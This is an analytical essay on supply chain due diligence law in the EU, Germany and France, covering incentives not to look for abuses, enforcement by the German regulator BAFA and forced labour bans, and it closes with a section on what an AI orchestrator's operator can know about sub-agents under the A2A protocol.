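The 2026 text therefore has no knowledge trigger for the first survey, but it applies to far fewer companies. The Commission had estimated that the 2024 version would cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 from elsewhere. Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) put the new number at 2,907 in *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, a joint analysis for the environmental law organisations ClientEarth and Frank Bold. They stress that these companies must still identify and address harm across their entire supply chains. They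 criticise the size threshold because international standards expect due diligence from businesses of any size, and recommend that member states cover more companies.

Member states must write the rules into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. Companies will report on their due diligence for financial years starting in 2030 or later. Article 4 bars member states from introducing due diligence duties that diverge from Article 8, so a national parliament cannot simply restore the 2024 mapping. If the German coalition replaces the LkSG as it plans, about 150 companies will have to look for risks before any warning arrives. Several thousand others will no longer have to do the yearly risk analysis or meet the duty triggered by substantiated knowledge.

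### Whether a company can keep information unavailable

The new Article 8 bases the scoping exercise "solely" on reasonably available information, which gives companies a new reason to have as little of it as possible.

How well this works depends on whether "reasonably available" information means what the company has or what it could easily get. *Omnibus I* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the exercise as based on information that is "already" reasonably available, which would favour a company that has never collected any. The adopted article does not contain the word "already", so an authority could count a well-known report on Spanish fruit farms as available even if nobody at the supermarket had downloaded it. But recital 39 in the EU directive's preamble leaves companies "flexibility in judging what information is reasonably available to them" and adds that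 scoping will generally rule out asking business partners. Courts use recitals to interpret a directive, although a recital cannot override an article.

Some of the relevant information lies outside the company's control. Article 8 requires companies to take account of risk factors such as the sector, the product, and how well a country's authorities enforce the law. A supermarket knows that it sells Spanish oranges, and anyone can find out how the industry treats seasonal workers, even if the supermarket refuses to visit the farm. The scoping exercise also covers general areas, not individual firms, so it does not matter if the supermarket has never heard of the farmer.

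Other information exists only if the company asks for it. The valve manufacturer may buy its metal from a trader and keep no record of the mine or even the country. It could still learn from trade statistics where such metal usually comes from, but it could argue that its own supply probably came from somewhere safer. It can leave traceability clauses out of its contracts, stay away from industry initiatives that collect cases, and keep its purchasing records in a form that nobody can search by country. Each of these decisions has an innocent explanation, such as cost. An authority would have to show that a reasonable company of that size would have had the information.

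If a deliberately thin scoping exercise has a 50% chance of getting past the authority, the fine must double, from €333,000 to about €667,000 per farm, to make the supermarket look properly. Article 5 discourages such exercises to some extent by requiring companies to keep, for at least five years, the documents that show what they did. An authority can then see which sources a company consulted and ask why it left out the obvious ones.

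Poor information also helps a company under the rule on ties, because the less precisely it distinguishes between its risks, the more of them it will rate as equal. A supermarket that has studied its supply chain will know that abuse is more severe on the farms than at the packing house. One with only a vague idea of both may rate "fruit from Spain" as a single medium risk at every stage. It can then claim that the risks are equal and start with the packing house, its direct partner.

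The wording of the tie rule makes this easier, because equal likelihood *or* equal severity seems to be enough. Suppose late payment is as likely at the packing house as on the farm, but farm workers also lose their passports and sleep in sheds. On a literal reading, the supermarket may begin with the packing house because the likelihood is equal. Germany, supported by the Netherlands, objected to this reading in a statement for the minutes, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It interprets the rule as requiring the risks to be equal in both respects. It argued that the rest of the directive always links likelihood and severity with "and", as the UN and OECD texts do. It added that, on the literal reading, direct suppliers could face questions about risks that are likely but fairly harmless.

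Germany asked the Commission to confirm its view in the guidance due by July 2027. In the same minutes, France asked for clarification of how far the duty to identify risks extends when some of a company's partners are indirect. Such statements show what governments wanted, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that it cannot use them to interpret a provision whose wording does not refer to them. Even without the statement, Germany's reading is more convincing, because a company that compares its risks only by likelihood would ignore half of what it must look for under Article 8(2). But a supermarket that prefers the packing house has a respectable argument based on the literal meaning of "or".

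A knowledge trigger still applies between assessments. The 2024 text required companies to reassess their operations and partners at least every year, which the Omnibus I Directive changed to at least every five years. They must reassess sooner after a significant change, or when there are reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen or that their measures no longer work. If the farmer starts withholding wages a year after an assessment, the supermarket may have no duty to look at him again for four years unless information reaches it. During that time, its position resembles the one under the German Act.

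The scoping exercise generally removes most of the reward for ignorance in industries whose problems are publicly known, but much less of it in obscure industries, where little information is available because nobody has looked.

### Garments finished at home in India

Home-based garment work is a hard case for this system, because the problem is well known in general but almost invisible in any particular factory. Women in Delhi and Tiruppur cut threads, sew on buttons and embroider clothes for European shops in the rooms where they cook and sleep, for a fixed sum per piece. An article by Shloka Muraka, a master's student in Berlin, presented by Kassab (2026) in *Voices in Transition #6*, cites a 2022 study by von Broembsen in which 58 per cent of 340 garment factories in Delhi and Bengaluru passed work on to homeworkers. Before the pandemic, these women earned between a third and a half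 of the minimum wage and had to pay for their own workspace and equipment. They are several subcontracts away from the brand, and many never learn its name.

Muraka is only partly right that the 2026 amendments move homeworkers out of sight by limiting what European companies have to find out from their suppliers. The study is public, so a clothing brand that buys from Delhi can hardly claim that information about the risk was not reasonably available. Its scoping exercise should mark the finishing of Indian garments as a high-risk area, and the brand then has to assess that area in depth, even though it has no contract with any of the women who do this work.

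For the in-depth assessment, the brand needs to know which of its factories give out work to homeworkers, and the factory owner knows this. He has good reason to deny it, because homeworkers let him meet urgent orders without hiring staff or adding machines. An inspector will see only the people who work in the factory, and Muraka expects that more audits would do little to close the gap. The limits on questioning allow the brand to ask the owner, even if the factory has only 200 employees, because there is seldom another way to find out what one owner does. They also allow the brand to talk to the women who work at home or to organisations that represent them. But a brand that would prefer not to know can ask the owner and put his denial on file.

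If a brand buys from ten factories like those in the survey, and each decides independently whether to use homeworkers, the probability that none does is 0.42<sup>10</sup>, or less than one in 5,000. Ten denials in the brand's file would therefore not be credible. Under the words "should have been identified", an authority could conclude that the brand should have identified home-based work in its chain without having to prove which factory it happens in. The German test of substantiated knowledge might well lead to the same result, since the study alone could count as an indication. However, the CSDDD would oblige the brand to survey its chain before anyone had brought the study to its attention.

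Knowing about home-based work would be expensive for the brand. Muraka traces such work partly to the brands, which set short deadlines and threaten to move their orders to other countries. Article 10 requires a company to change its own purchasing practices where relevant, and longer deadlines and higher prices would raise the cost of every garment. The brand therefore has a strong incentive to accept the factory owner's answer.

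### The French risk map

The French Duty of Vigilance Act of March 2017 is the older test of a duty to map risks. It applies to companies that, together with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a vigilance plan, which begins with a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks of serious harm to people and the environment. They must then use the map to check their subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers regularly. The Act covers suppliers with which the company has an "established commercial relationship". Lawyers disagree about whether such a relationship can run through a middleman, so it is uncertain whether a French supermarket would have to include the orange farm.

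The French postal group La Poste had published a risk map, but the trade union SUD PTT sued the group after disputes over undocumented migrants who worked for subcontractors of its parcel business. The Paris judicial court ruled for the union in December 2023, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on 17 June 2025. The map described broad categories of risk without showing which of the group's activities caused the harm or which risks to address first, so it was too general to guide checks on subcontractors. La Poste had to draw up a map that ranked its risks properly and base its checks on it, but the judges left the choice of specific protective measures to the company.

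Companies have a reason to draw vague risk maps that take little work, and the ruling addresses such maps. By the same standard, a supermarket's map with the single entry "agriculture: labour rights" would fail. An entry that named fruit picking by seasonal workers in certain regions, gave reasons and compared the risk with others would be much more likely to pass.

The EU's scoping exercise demands less than the French risk map, since recital 39 frees companies from systematically identifying harm at individual firms. But the in-depth assessment depends on the result, so the exercise has to distinguish between areas. A supervisory authority could therefore borrow the French reasoning without asking for as much detail. It is less clear whether France can keep its stricter map. Article 4 prohibits divergent national duties, but it applies without prejudice to Article 1(2), under which the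 directive is not grounds for lowering the protection national law already provides.

French law lacks the fine that the model relies on. Parliament had planned one of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in 2017 because the Act described the companies' duties too vaguely for a punishment. A court can order a company to correct its plan and can add a penalty for each day of delay. A company that waits for such an order pays for a map it already had a duty to draw up, and until then it saves the cost of the map and of the measures it would have led to. Bad publicity and lawsuits for damages give French companies other reasons to comply, but the incentive to comply early is still much weaker than it would be with a fine for the years without a proper map.

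### Cost, and the questionnaires that reach small suppliers

A duty to look first costs money even where nothing is wrong. In the worked example, inspecting a farm is worth the cost to society only if the chance that it abuses its workers is at least one in 160. Suppose the supermarket has 2,000 producers in its supply chain. Fifty are fruit farms where the chance of abuse is one in ten, and at the other 1,950 it is one in a thousand. Inspecting the fifty farms costs €1 million and should reveal about five abuses. Inspecting the others costs €39 million and should reveal about two.

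This is an argument against a duty to inspect everyone, and also for splitting the duty into a survey and an in-depth assessment. The survey only has to be good enough to separate the fifty farms from the rest. About two abuses then remain undiscovered unless somebody reports them. The Omnibus I Directive openly allows for such gaps. Under recital 40, companies need not identify every harm, and they face no penalty for missing one if they complied in full. Under Article 9, a company that sets its priorities properly does not risk a penalty merely for leaving a less significant harm until later. This also gives companies less reason to fear discovering problems, because a company that finds ten may begin with the worst.

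Smaller firms do part of the work, although the law does not cover them. A packing house that supplies twenty supermarkets may receive twenty questionnaires, each in a different format. Legal experts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre blame this burden on superficial, automated questionnaires, especially in Germany, and on software that does not let suppliers reuse their answers. They welcome the rule that companies must use the information they already have before they ask small partners for more. Norwegian companies, which must map risks before any warning arrives, also sent out too many questionnaires at first, so that duty does not prevent the problem by itself.

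Narrowing the duty to direct suppliers would probably not have helped the packing house. Companies would have had to question only their direct suppliers as a matter of course, and those are the firms they can most easily send a form to. NOVA BHRE's *Omnibus I*, written by practitioners, argued in October 2025 that a focus on direct suppliers raises costs and diverts resources from the worst risks. Shift called the simplification an illusion, since lenders, investors and other laws already require many companies to look across the whole chain, and these companies would have had to run two systems side by side. *Omnibus I Revision of the Supply Chain Directive*, from the German think tank cep, also predicted that the restriction would bring companies little relief, and noted that relief for smaller firms shifts bureaucracy to larger ones.

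Legislators can protect small suppliers more directly. *Towards a Balanced Omnibus Proposal*, a policy brief from the German organisation Germanwatch (Healy, Bing and colleagues, 2025), proposed banning companies from unfairly passing due diligence duties down the chain and requiring them to justify their requests for information. The final directive adopts a milder version of the second idea. Requests should be targeted, reasonable and proportionate (Recital 41), and companies may obtain information through industry initiatives so that suppliers do not have to answer the same question repeatedly.

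Companies could also use these protections as an excuse. A supermarket might say that it never learned where its oranges came from because the packing house has fewer than 5,000 employees and the law discourages questions. This excuse would usually fail, because only the packing house has the list of its growers, and the supermarket may ask for information it cannot reasonably obtain elsewhere. The packing house also cannot withhold the list simply by calling it a trade secret. Article 5(3), which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, protects trade secrets but makes an exception for the identity of direct and indirect partners where a company needs it for its due diligence and can justify the request.

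## Guidance, enforcement and rules that do not depend on knowledge

Even without an amendment to the statute, an authority can change what a company gains by not looking. It can advise companies to look, be more lenient with those that do, and punish those that break the rules. Legislators can also write rules that do not depend on knowledge, such as a ban on goods made with forced labour whether or not the seller knew how they were made.

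### What BAFA recommends before any warning

BAFA's guidance partly explains what the LkSG requires and partly recommends more, according to its overview page, *Guidances*. For indirect suppliers, *Identifying, weighting and prioritizing risks*, the 2022 guidance on risk analysis, recommends, but does not require, that companies that already know of potentially high risks deeper in the supply chain include that part of the chain in their yearly analysis. Its example is a chocolate manufacturer that has known about problems in cocoa farming for years. The manufacturer considers the farms every year, joins an industry initiative against child labour, and adapts its purchasing because of low wages.

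BAFA also argues that companies that consider such risks from the beginning avoid the high cost of an ad hoc analysis later. In the worked example, this would rarely persuade the supermarket. A warning about an existing abuse arrives only 2 per cent of the time, so looking early would pay off only if the ad hoc analysis cost €5 million more than an ordinary inspection. If warnings were certain to arrive, an extra cost of €200,000 would be enough. The argument is therefore strongest for notorious products such as cocoa.

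The recommendation is also aimed at companies that already know of high risks, most of which probably have substantiated knowledge anyway. For other companies, BAFA suggests a cursory review of public information and encourages them to make their supply chains more transparent over time. The law firm Bird & Bird points out that the recommendation on indirect suppliers goes beyond the LkSG and says companies should decide for themselves whether to follow it.

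### Fewer questionnaires and better questions

In February 2025 BAFA came out against mass questionnaires. Its *FAQ zum risikobasierten Vorgehen* describes a search in stages. A company first gets an overview from its own purchasing data. It then uses studies, media reports and indices to identify risky sectors, countries and raw materials, normally without writing to any supplier. It looks more closely only in those areas, for example by reviewing audits and complaints or talking to workers' representatives. Writing to every supplier does not meet the Act's requirements, and suppliers who receive such letters can report the sender to BAFA anonymously.

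This makes it easier to look for risks, and one part of the advice directly counters the incentive not to look. A company may ignore suppliers in areas where it has found no risk, but it should give suppliers whose risk is unclear the same priority as those with severe or likely risks. If a supermarket applied this to the whole chain, not knowing who grew its oranges would be a reason to start with the growers. But the company decides whether a risk is absent or unclear, and a superficial search can make an unclear risk look absent. BAFA tries to prevent this by expecting companies to document and justify gaps in their data and to show that they tried to fill them.

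BAFA's *Collaboration in the supply chain between obliged enterprises and their suppliers* states that a company cannot transfer its duties to suppliers and should propose a fair division of the cost of remedies. It also acknowledges that traders fear customers will bypass them once they reveal their sources, and suggests non-disclosure agreements. If a supplier still refuses, the company should record what it asked for, why the request failed and what else it tried.

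BAFA also recommends industry initiatives, and sharing costs can reduce the incentive not to look. If four supermarkets split the cost of the inspection and any measures equally, not looking would save each of them €25,000 on the orange farm instead of €100,000.

### The limits of non-binding guidance

Courts do not have to follow BAFA's reading of the Act. In ADVANT Beiten's *FAQ Paper of the German Federal Office for Economic Affairs* (2025), two lawyers note that no court had ruled on the questions it raises, and they doubt that the advice is practical. A large company may have more than 10,000 direct suppliers, so even if only a tenth are in risky areas, it has to examine a thousand. They call contacting raw material producers several stages away "more of an adventure than part of normal business".

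Lawyers warn companies not to ignore the guidance, because BAFA can investigate and fine them, and a court may overturn the fine only much later. The law firm Linklaters said the guidelines on cooperation put companies in a difficult position after they had gone to great trouble to question their suppliers. The influence of the guidance therefore depends largely on whether companies expect BAFA to investigate.

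Guidance can also change what a company knows. The ministry's test for substantiated knowledge counts BAFA's own publications as possible indications, so a handout on wages at Spanish fruit farms could oblige every supermarket that buys from them to act. BAFA had begun to build a database of risks by sector, country and raw material, but only for its own use. It has since abandoned the project because of the cost and effort, according to the federal government's answer to questions from the Greens in parliament, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026). Publishing such a database would probably have reduced companies' ignorance more than advising them to be curious.

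The European Commission has until 26 July 2027 to issue guidelines on the CSDDD, two years before companies must comply. The guidelines could settle questions that the amended Article 8 leaves open, above all whether "reasonably available" information includes what a company could find with a short search. If the Commission says it does, a company that lacks information because it did not search will have a weak defence, although the EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the term differently.

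Human Rights Watch made a submission to the Commission in July 2026, and its *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) calls strong guidelines vital to the law. Practitioners, lawyers and academics have asked the EU not to delay the guidelines further (Business and Human Rights Centre, *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*). The timing matters because companies will decide how to collect and store supplier data well before 2029, and a system that cannot trace a product to its country of origin is expensive to replace.

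### Leniency for companies that look

Most of the cost of looking for abuses comes from having to act on them, so limiting that obligation reduces the incentive not to look. The LkSG and the CSDDD both impose obligations of means and let companies deal with the worst problems first. Suppose the supermarket spends €1 million inspecting fifty fruit farms, finds the expected five abuses, and spends €2 million on the two worst. A competitor that inspects none expects one warning, and therefore €1 million in measures. Not looking saves €2 million, compared with €5 million if the supermarket had to address all five abuses at once. The pickers on the other three farms, however, have to wait for a remedy.

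This leniency can also protect companies that barely try. BAFA promises to consider plausible accounts of a company's approach, and a company can write a plausible account of a superficial search. BAFA therefore rejects some of the evidence that is easiest to produce, such as blanket assurances from suppliers, and membership of a certification scheme does not release a company from its duties. BAFA also warns that an audit may miss problems because the auditor has too little time, wants to please the client or takes a bribe. These limits help only if someone examines the company's evidence critically.

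The exclusion of new civil liability in section 3(3) of the LkSG is a less useful form of protection. It may reassure lawyers who fear what an inspection report would reveal in court, but it equally protects a supermarket that never inspected its supplier's farm, so it gives companies no reason to inspect.

Legal protection meant to encourage companies to look for violations has to be conditional on their looking. The US Environmental Protection Agency took this approach in its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000. If a company discovers a violation through an audit or a similar systematic check, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. If the discovery was not systematic, the agency reduces that part by 75 per cent. A company that searches carelessly and finds nothing gets no reduction.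 The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

Researchers disagree about how much the policy has achieved. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those the agency found itself. The reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have looked mainly where they expected to find little, or reported only the harmless violations they found.

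Toffel and Short reached a more favourable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less, though such facilities may have been better managed to begin with. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor record.

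The policy can reward discovery with a discount because American environmental law generally imposes civil fines whether or not the polluter knew of the violation. Under the LkSG, a supermarket without substantiated knowledge of abuse at the farm owes no fine, so there is nothing to discount. A discount would also not reduce the supermarket's largest expense, the million euros for the measures. A German audit policy would make more sense for the packing house, where the supermarket can be in breach without knowing of any abuse.

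### BAFA's enforcement record

BAFA can check companies without a complaint or a news report to prompt it. In 2025 it estimated that it could open about 1,100 such checks, focusing on the yearly risk analysis and the policy statement, but it opened 308. That September, the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed it to stop reviewing company reports, expand its communication work and limit fines to serious accusations. The figures in the table come from two government answers to parliament, the one to the Greens and an earlier one to the Left party, Bundesregierung (2025).

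| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the LkSG | 84 (August 2025) | 40 (July 2026) |
| New checks on BAFA's own initiative, without a tip | 308 (all of 2025) | None (January to May 2026) |
| Checks completed | 386 (January to September 2025) | 331 (October 2025 to May 2026) |
| Proceedings for fines closed | 11 (January to September 2025) | 3 (October 2025 to May 2026) |

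BAFA completed almost as many checks per month after the instruction as before, but mainly by working through old cases. From January to May 2026 it opened 13 new checks of its own, all because of tips. Like the supermarket, it therefore learns about new problems at indirect suppliers largely from outsiders, and neither finds out about problems at a farm if no one raises a warning.

Workers can also file an application asking BAFA to act. By autumn 2025 BAFA had received 557 complaints and tips, but 76 per cent of them had nothing to do with the Act's duties or concerned companies the Act does not cover. It had taken up 74 complaints and had not issued an order, a fine or a formal warning in any of them. In the first half of 2026, BAFA received 137 more applications, opened 85 investigations and completed three. The Left pointed out in its questions that workers often cannot know which German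 company they supply, or whether the Act covers it, since there is no public list. The government rejected the claim that this effectively shuts workers out.

There may be few fines because companies comply. According to ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025), BAFA certified that companies had implemented the Act well or very well. The Greens draw a similar conclusion from 851 checks that BAFA made on its own initiative in 2024. Of the 164 checks without a specific cause that BAFA completed from January to May 2026, only 14 found a breach, though 103 ended with official advice. But these checks mainly concerned the yearly analysis, which leaves out the farm, so they are weak evidence of how companies treat distant suppliers.

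### How the September instruction changes the incentive

The coalition had agreed to punish only "massive" human rights violations. The German government explained that this covers due diligence breaches where someone's human rights have actually been violated, whichever right is involved. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to apply supply chain law in “restrained and business-friendly” way* reports that the ministry used narrower wording, referring to "especially grave" violations and telling BAFA to take up cases "very restrictively".

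On either reading, a company can neglect its analysis without risking a fine as long as nobody suffers a violation or nobody finds out about it. The fine for not looking has become a fine for overlooking an abuse, which in the worked example has to be ten times as high to have the same effect. There is currently no fine for a missing risk analysis because BAFA already applies the government's bill, which would delete nine of the thirteen offences. BAFA changed its practice on 1 October 2025, including for pending cases, according to Jones Day's *German Regulator Adjusts Enforcement Practice Regarding the German Supply Chain Act*. The law firm notes that an instruction could let BAFA apply the bill early because the LkSG does not provide for private enforcement. If workers could sue, the ministry's instruction to BAFA could not have suspended the consequences of a breach.

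An investigation by the broadcaster ZDF suggests that the ministry also influenced staffing. Of the 101 posts in BAFA's supply chain department, 83 were filled in August 2026, and only 38 of those staff were working on supply chain controls, ZDFheute reported. Two people headed all eight of its units. In an internal letter that ZDF obtained, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's available staff in other areas. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law in Trier, said that a lack of staff becomes a problem for the rule of law when it means that enforcement is no longer assured.

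The German government gave parliament a different account. It said BAFA had reassigned 43 people on its own responsibility, 19 of them temporarily to subsidies for electric cars, and had informed the ministry. It maintained that BAFA fully performs its legal tasks, but conceded that the 2026 inspection plan was still not ready in July and that a handout on remedies, which the Greens said had been due in December 2025, was still awaiting approval.

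A better standard would not have solved the problem with so few checks. Suppose German law had already contained the EU's duty to survey the whole chain, and a supermarket saved €5 million a year by having no risk map. The 308 checks in 2025 reached at most 6 per cent of the 5,200 companies under the LkSG. Even if every check had uncovered a missing map and led to a fine of €45 million, the maximum under EU rules for the smallest company they cover, the expected fine would have been about €2.7 million, so the supermarket would still have been better off without a map. With 1,100 checks, the expected fine would have been about €9.5 million, enough to make mapping worthwhile.

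No authority imposes the maximum fine on every offender, so real fines would deter less. Some checks would also have to look for weak maps, not just missing ones. But if Germany covers only 150 companies in future, 308 checks a year would be enough to check each one twice. The narrower EU law could therefore be better enforced than the LkSG, if the government does not shrink the authority to match.

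### The loss of EU-wide civil liability

Lawsuits can make up for an authority that does not act, because the victims decide whether to bring them. The Omnibus I Directive removed from the CSDDD a claim for damages that covered harm a company intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end, including harm it should have identified. Under that claim, a supermarket could have been liable for harm it did not know about because it never looked. Each member state now decides whether its own law offers such a claim.

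If the workers in the worked example could recover their whole loss of €5 million, looking would be cheaper for the supermarket only if at least one in four hidden abuses led to a successful claim. That seems unlikely, because seasonal workers may not know who sells the fruit. The 2024 directive also ruled out liability for damage that only a business partner had caused, so the supermarket could have argued that the farmer alone withheld the wages.

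The removal therefore probably matters less for isolated abuses on small farms than for large disasters, such as a factory collapse, where victims are numerous, know which brands they worked for and can find lawyers. It also ended a threat that would have remained even if a government told its authority to stop imposing fines.

### Bans and presumptions

A product ban applies whether or not the seller knew about the violation. The EU Forced Labour Regulation of 2024, due to apply from 14 December 2027, prohibits selling products in the EU, or exporting them from it, if forced labour was involved at any stage of their production. It covers companies of every size and creates no new due diligence duty. The authorities have to prove the forced labour, and they investigate when they have a "substantiated concern", meaning a reasonable indication based on verifiable facts. An investigation therefore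 depends on what the authority knows, and a company that avoids looking cannot stop the authority from learning about forced labour through the press.

Suppose the orange farmer has taken his pickers' passports and forces them to work. If an authority proves it, the supermarket has to withdraw the oranges and everything made from them, at a cost of €2 million. If its own inspector finds out first, it can switch to another grower for €100,000. Considering only the ban, and assuming again that one farm in ten is affected, inspecting costs €30,000 on average. If the authority detects one case in five, not inspecting costs €40,000 on average, so the supermarket inspects. If it detects only one in ten, not inspecting costs €20,000, and the incentive not to look returns. Even a ban that applies regardless of what the supermarket knows therefore encourages inspection only if detection is likely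 enough, as in Arlen's model of corporate crime.

The ban also encourages companies to look for forced labour, partly because leaving the farm costs much less than the million euros for measures there. Leaving makes the oranges lawful, but the pickers may remain in forced labour. The regulation gives companies some reason to help the pickers, because an authority can lift a ban if companies show that they have eliminated the forced labour from the supply chain.

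The United States has gone further for one region. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, whose main rule took effect in June 2022, customs officers presume that goods involve forced labour if they were made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or come from a company on a government list. To import such goods, a company must rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence. Alternatively, it can show that its goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company.

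The American presumption reduces the value of ignorance more than the EU ban does. An importer of cotton shirts that cannot say where the cotton grew may lose the shipment even if no authority has heard of abuse at the farm. The importer has to collect records back to the field, and a supplier that refuses to provide them becomes a commercial risk. A legislator could not easily apply the same presumption to Spanish oranges, because it would punish the nine honest farms in ten along with the abusive one. The American rule rests on the judgment that forced labour in Xinjiang is a state programme and that independent inspections there are impossible.

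The presumption replaces companies' incentive not to know with an incentive to have the right documents. *Laundering Cotton* (2021), a study from Sheffield Hallam University, traced how cotton from Xinjiang could reach Western brands through manufacturers in other countries after the United States had banned imports of the region's cotton. In *Over-Exposed* (2023), Crawford and Murphy, also at Sheffield Hallam, reported that some solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains for the American market while still using materials from Xinjiang in products for other countries. They also found that the industry had become less open about its sources. A manufacturer that once published its suppliers' names now has a reason to keep them secret.

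Hiding evidence is harder than not collecting it, because somebody has to forge a document or lie to an official, and both can be crimes. Customs can also check some claims without the importer's papers, for instance by testing the isotopes in cotton, which vary with where it grew. The EU regulation discourages concealment by letting the authority decide on whatever other facts it has if a company refuses without good reason to provide information or gives misleading answers. But the authority can do this only after it opens an investigation, and a small importer of an obscure metal may never be questioned.

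## What an AI orchestrator can know about its sub-agents

Companies have begun to delegate work to software they cannot inspect. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can call on other programs. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. Other companies may run those sub-agents and may delegate some of the work further.

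Suppose a travel company runs an orchestrator that books trips. A customer wants to fly to Asia with a stopover, and the orchestrator has to find out whether she needs a transit visa. It sends the question and a scan of her passport to another vendor's visa agent. The visa agent forwards the scan to a third company's agent, which reads the passport and extracts her nationality and its expiry date. The visa vendor corresponds to the packing house, and the third company corresponds to the farm.

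The passport reader might get an expiry date wrong, so that the airline turns the customer away at the gate. The company behind it might also keep copies of the passports on a badly secured server. A customer will complain about being turned away, but she may never learn about the server.

### One task under the A2A protocol

The orchestrator and the visa agent need a common format for their exchanges. One such format is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the protocol now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps.

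The visa check would run as follows:

1. The orchestrator fetches the visa agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed address on the vendor's website that describes the agent and how to reach it.
2. It sends a message with the question and the scan.
3. The visa agent opens a task, gives it an identification number and reports its state, for example "submitted" or "working". For a simple request it may answer at once without opening a task.
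4. The orchestrator asks for the state from time to time, keeps a connection open for updates, or has the visa agent notify a web address.
5. The visa agent returns the result, here a short document on whether the customer needs a visa.

While the task is "working", the visa agent sends the scan to the passport reader. The orchestrator receives the same status report whether the visa agent does everything itself or calls ten other agents. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a list of the definitions in version 1, shows what the protocol provides for:

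| Information | What the orchestrator receives |
|---|---|
| Who runs the visa agent | The vendor's name, if the vendor fills in an optional field |
| What the agent can do | A description and a list of skills, in the vendor's words |
| Progress | The state of the task, sometimes with a short message |
| Earlier messages | As many recent ones as the orchestrator requests, or fewer if the vendor sets a lower limit |
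| Result | The finished document |
| The agent's model, tools, memory and plan | Nothing |
| Other agents involved, such as the passport reader | Nothing, unless the vendor volunteers it |

The gaps are deliberate. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, so that agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Vendors have reason to like this, since a visa vendor that named its passport reader might lose business to it. Traders have the same fear when a supermarket asks for their list of growers.

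A vendor can sign its card cryptographically, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare makes a narrower claim, that a valid signature proves nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. The travel company still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation that holds the key. The signature protects the company against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address, but it provides no information about the passport reader itself.

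The orchestrator may learn something about the rest of the chain when an agent further down needs permission. If the passport reader needs the customer's consent, it can pause its task and ask the visa agent, which can pause its own task and pass the request up to the orchestrator. The travel company then learns that something needs consent, though the vendor decides how much to explain.

Vendors can choose to reveal more. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional addition that records each call an agent makes to a tool or to another agent. If the visa vendor supports it, the travel company can see the call to the passport reader. If the company behind the passport reader supports it too, its own record appears inside the visa agent's, and so on down the chain until the first vendor that does not take part. Vendors write these records themselves, so a dishonest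 one could leave out a call, just as a packing house can give a false answer in a questionnaire.

### Where the operator's knowledge might sit

A duty triggered by knowledge applies only to a person or company whose knowledge counts, and an orchestrator is neither. The duty belongs to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is legally responsible for it, which here is the travel company.

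According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the Spanish data protection authority's guidance treats an AI agent as a technical means of processing data and leaves responsibility with whoever deploys it. The British regulator, the ICO, also holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for a simpler program. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement discounts, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

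Suppose the visa agent's status report contains the sentence "Passport scan sent to external reader, copy retained". A careful person who read it would ask questions. Whether the travel company knows about the copies depends on whose reading counts. The sentence, or the fact behind it, may be in four places.

If an engineer at the travel company, the operator, has read the report, the ordinary rules for attributing employees' knowledge to a company apply, and her knowledge may count as the company's even if she is not a manager.

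The travel company's servers may have saved the report without anyone reading it. The report then resembles the trade union's email in the unread inbox, which can count as the company's knowledge under the official German reading. Reading 100,000 visa checks a year at a minute each would take a person about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job, and the company might object that this is impractical. A language model could search them all for €200, assuming each exchange contains 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which models process text) and the model costs €1 per million tokens.

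The operator should therefore be held responsible for what such a search would have found. That does not mean it knows everything in the logs. If a search of 100,000 exchanges wrongly flags one in a hundred, people have to check 1,000 false alarms, and an operator that works through the flagged exchanges in a sensible order may reasonably reach the important one late.

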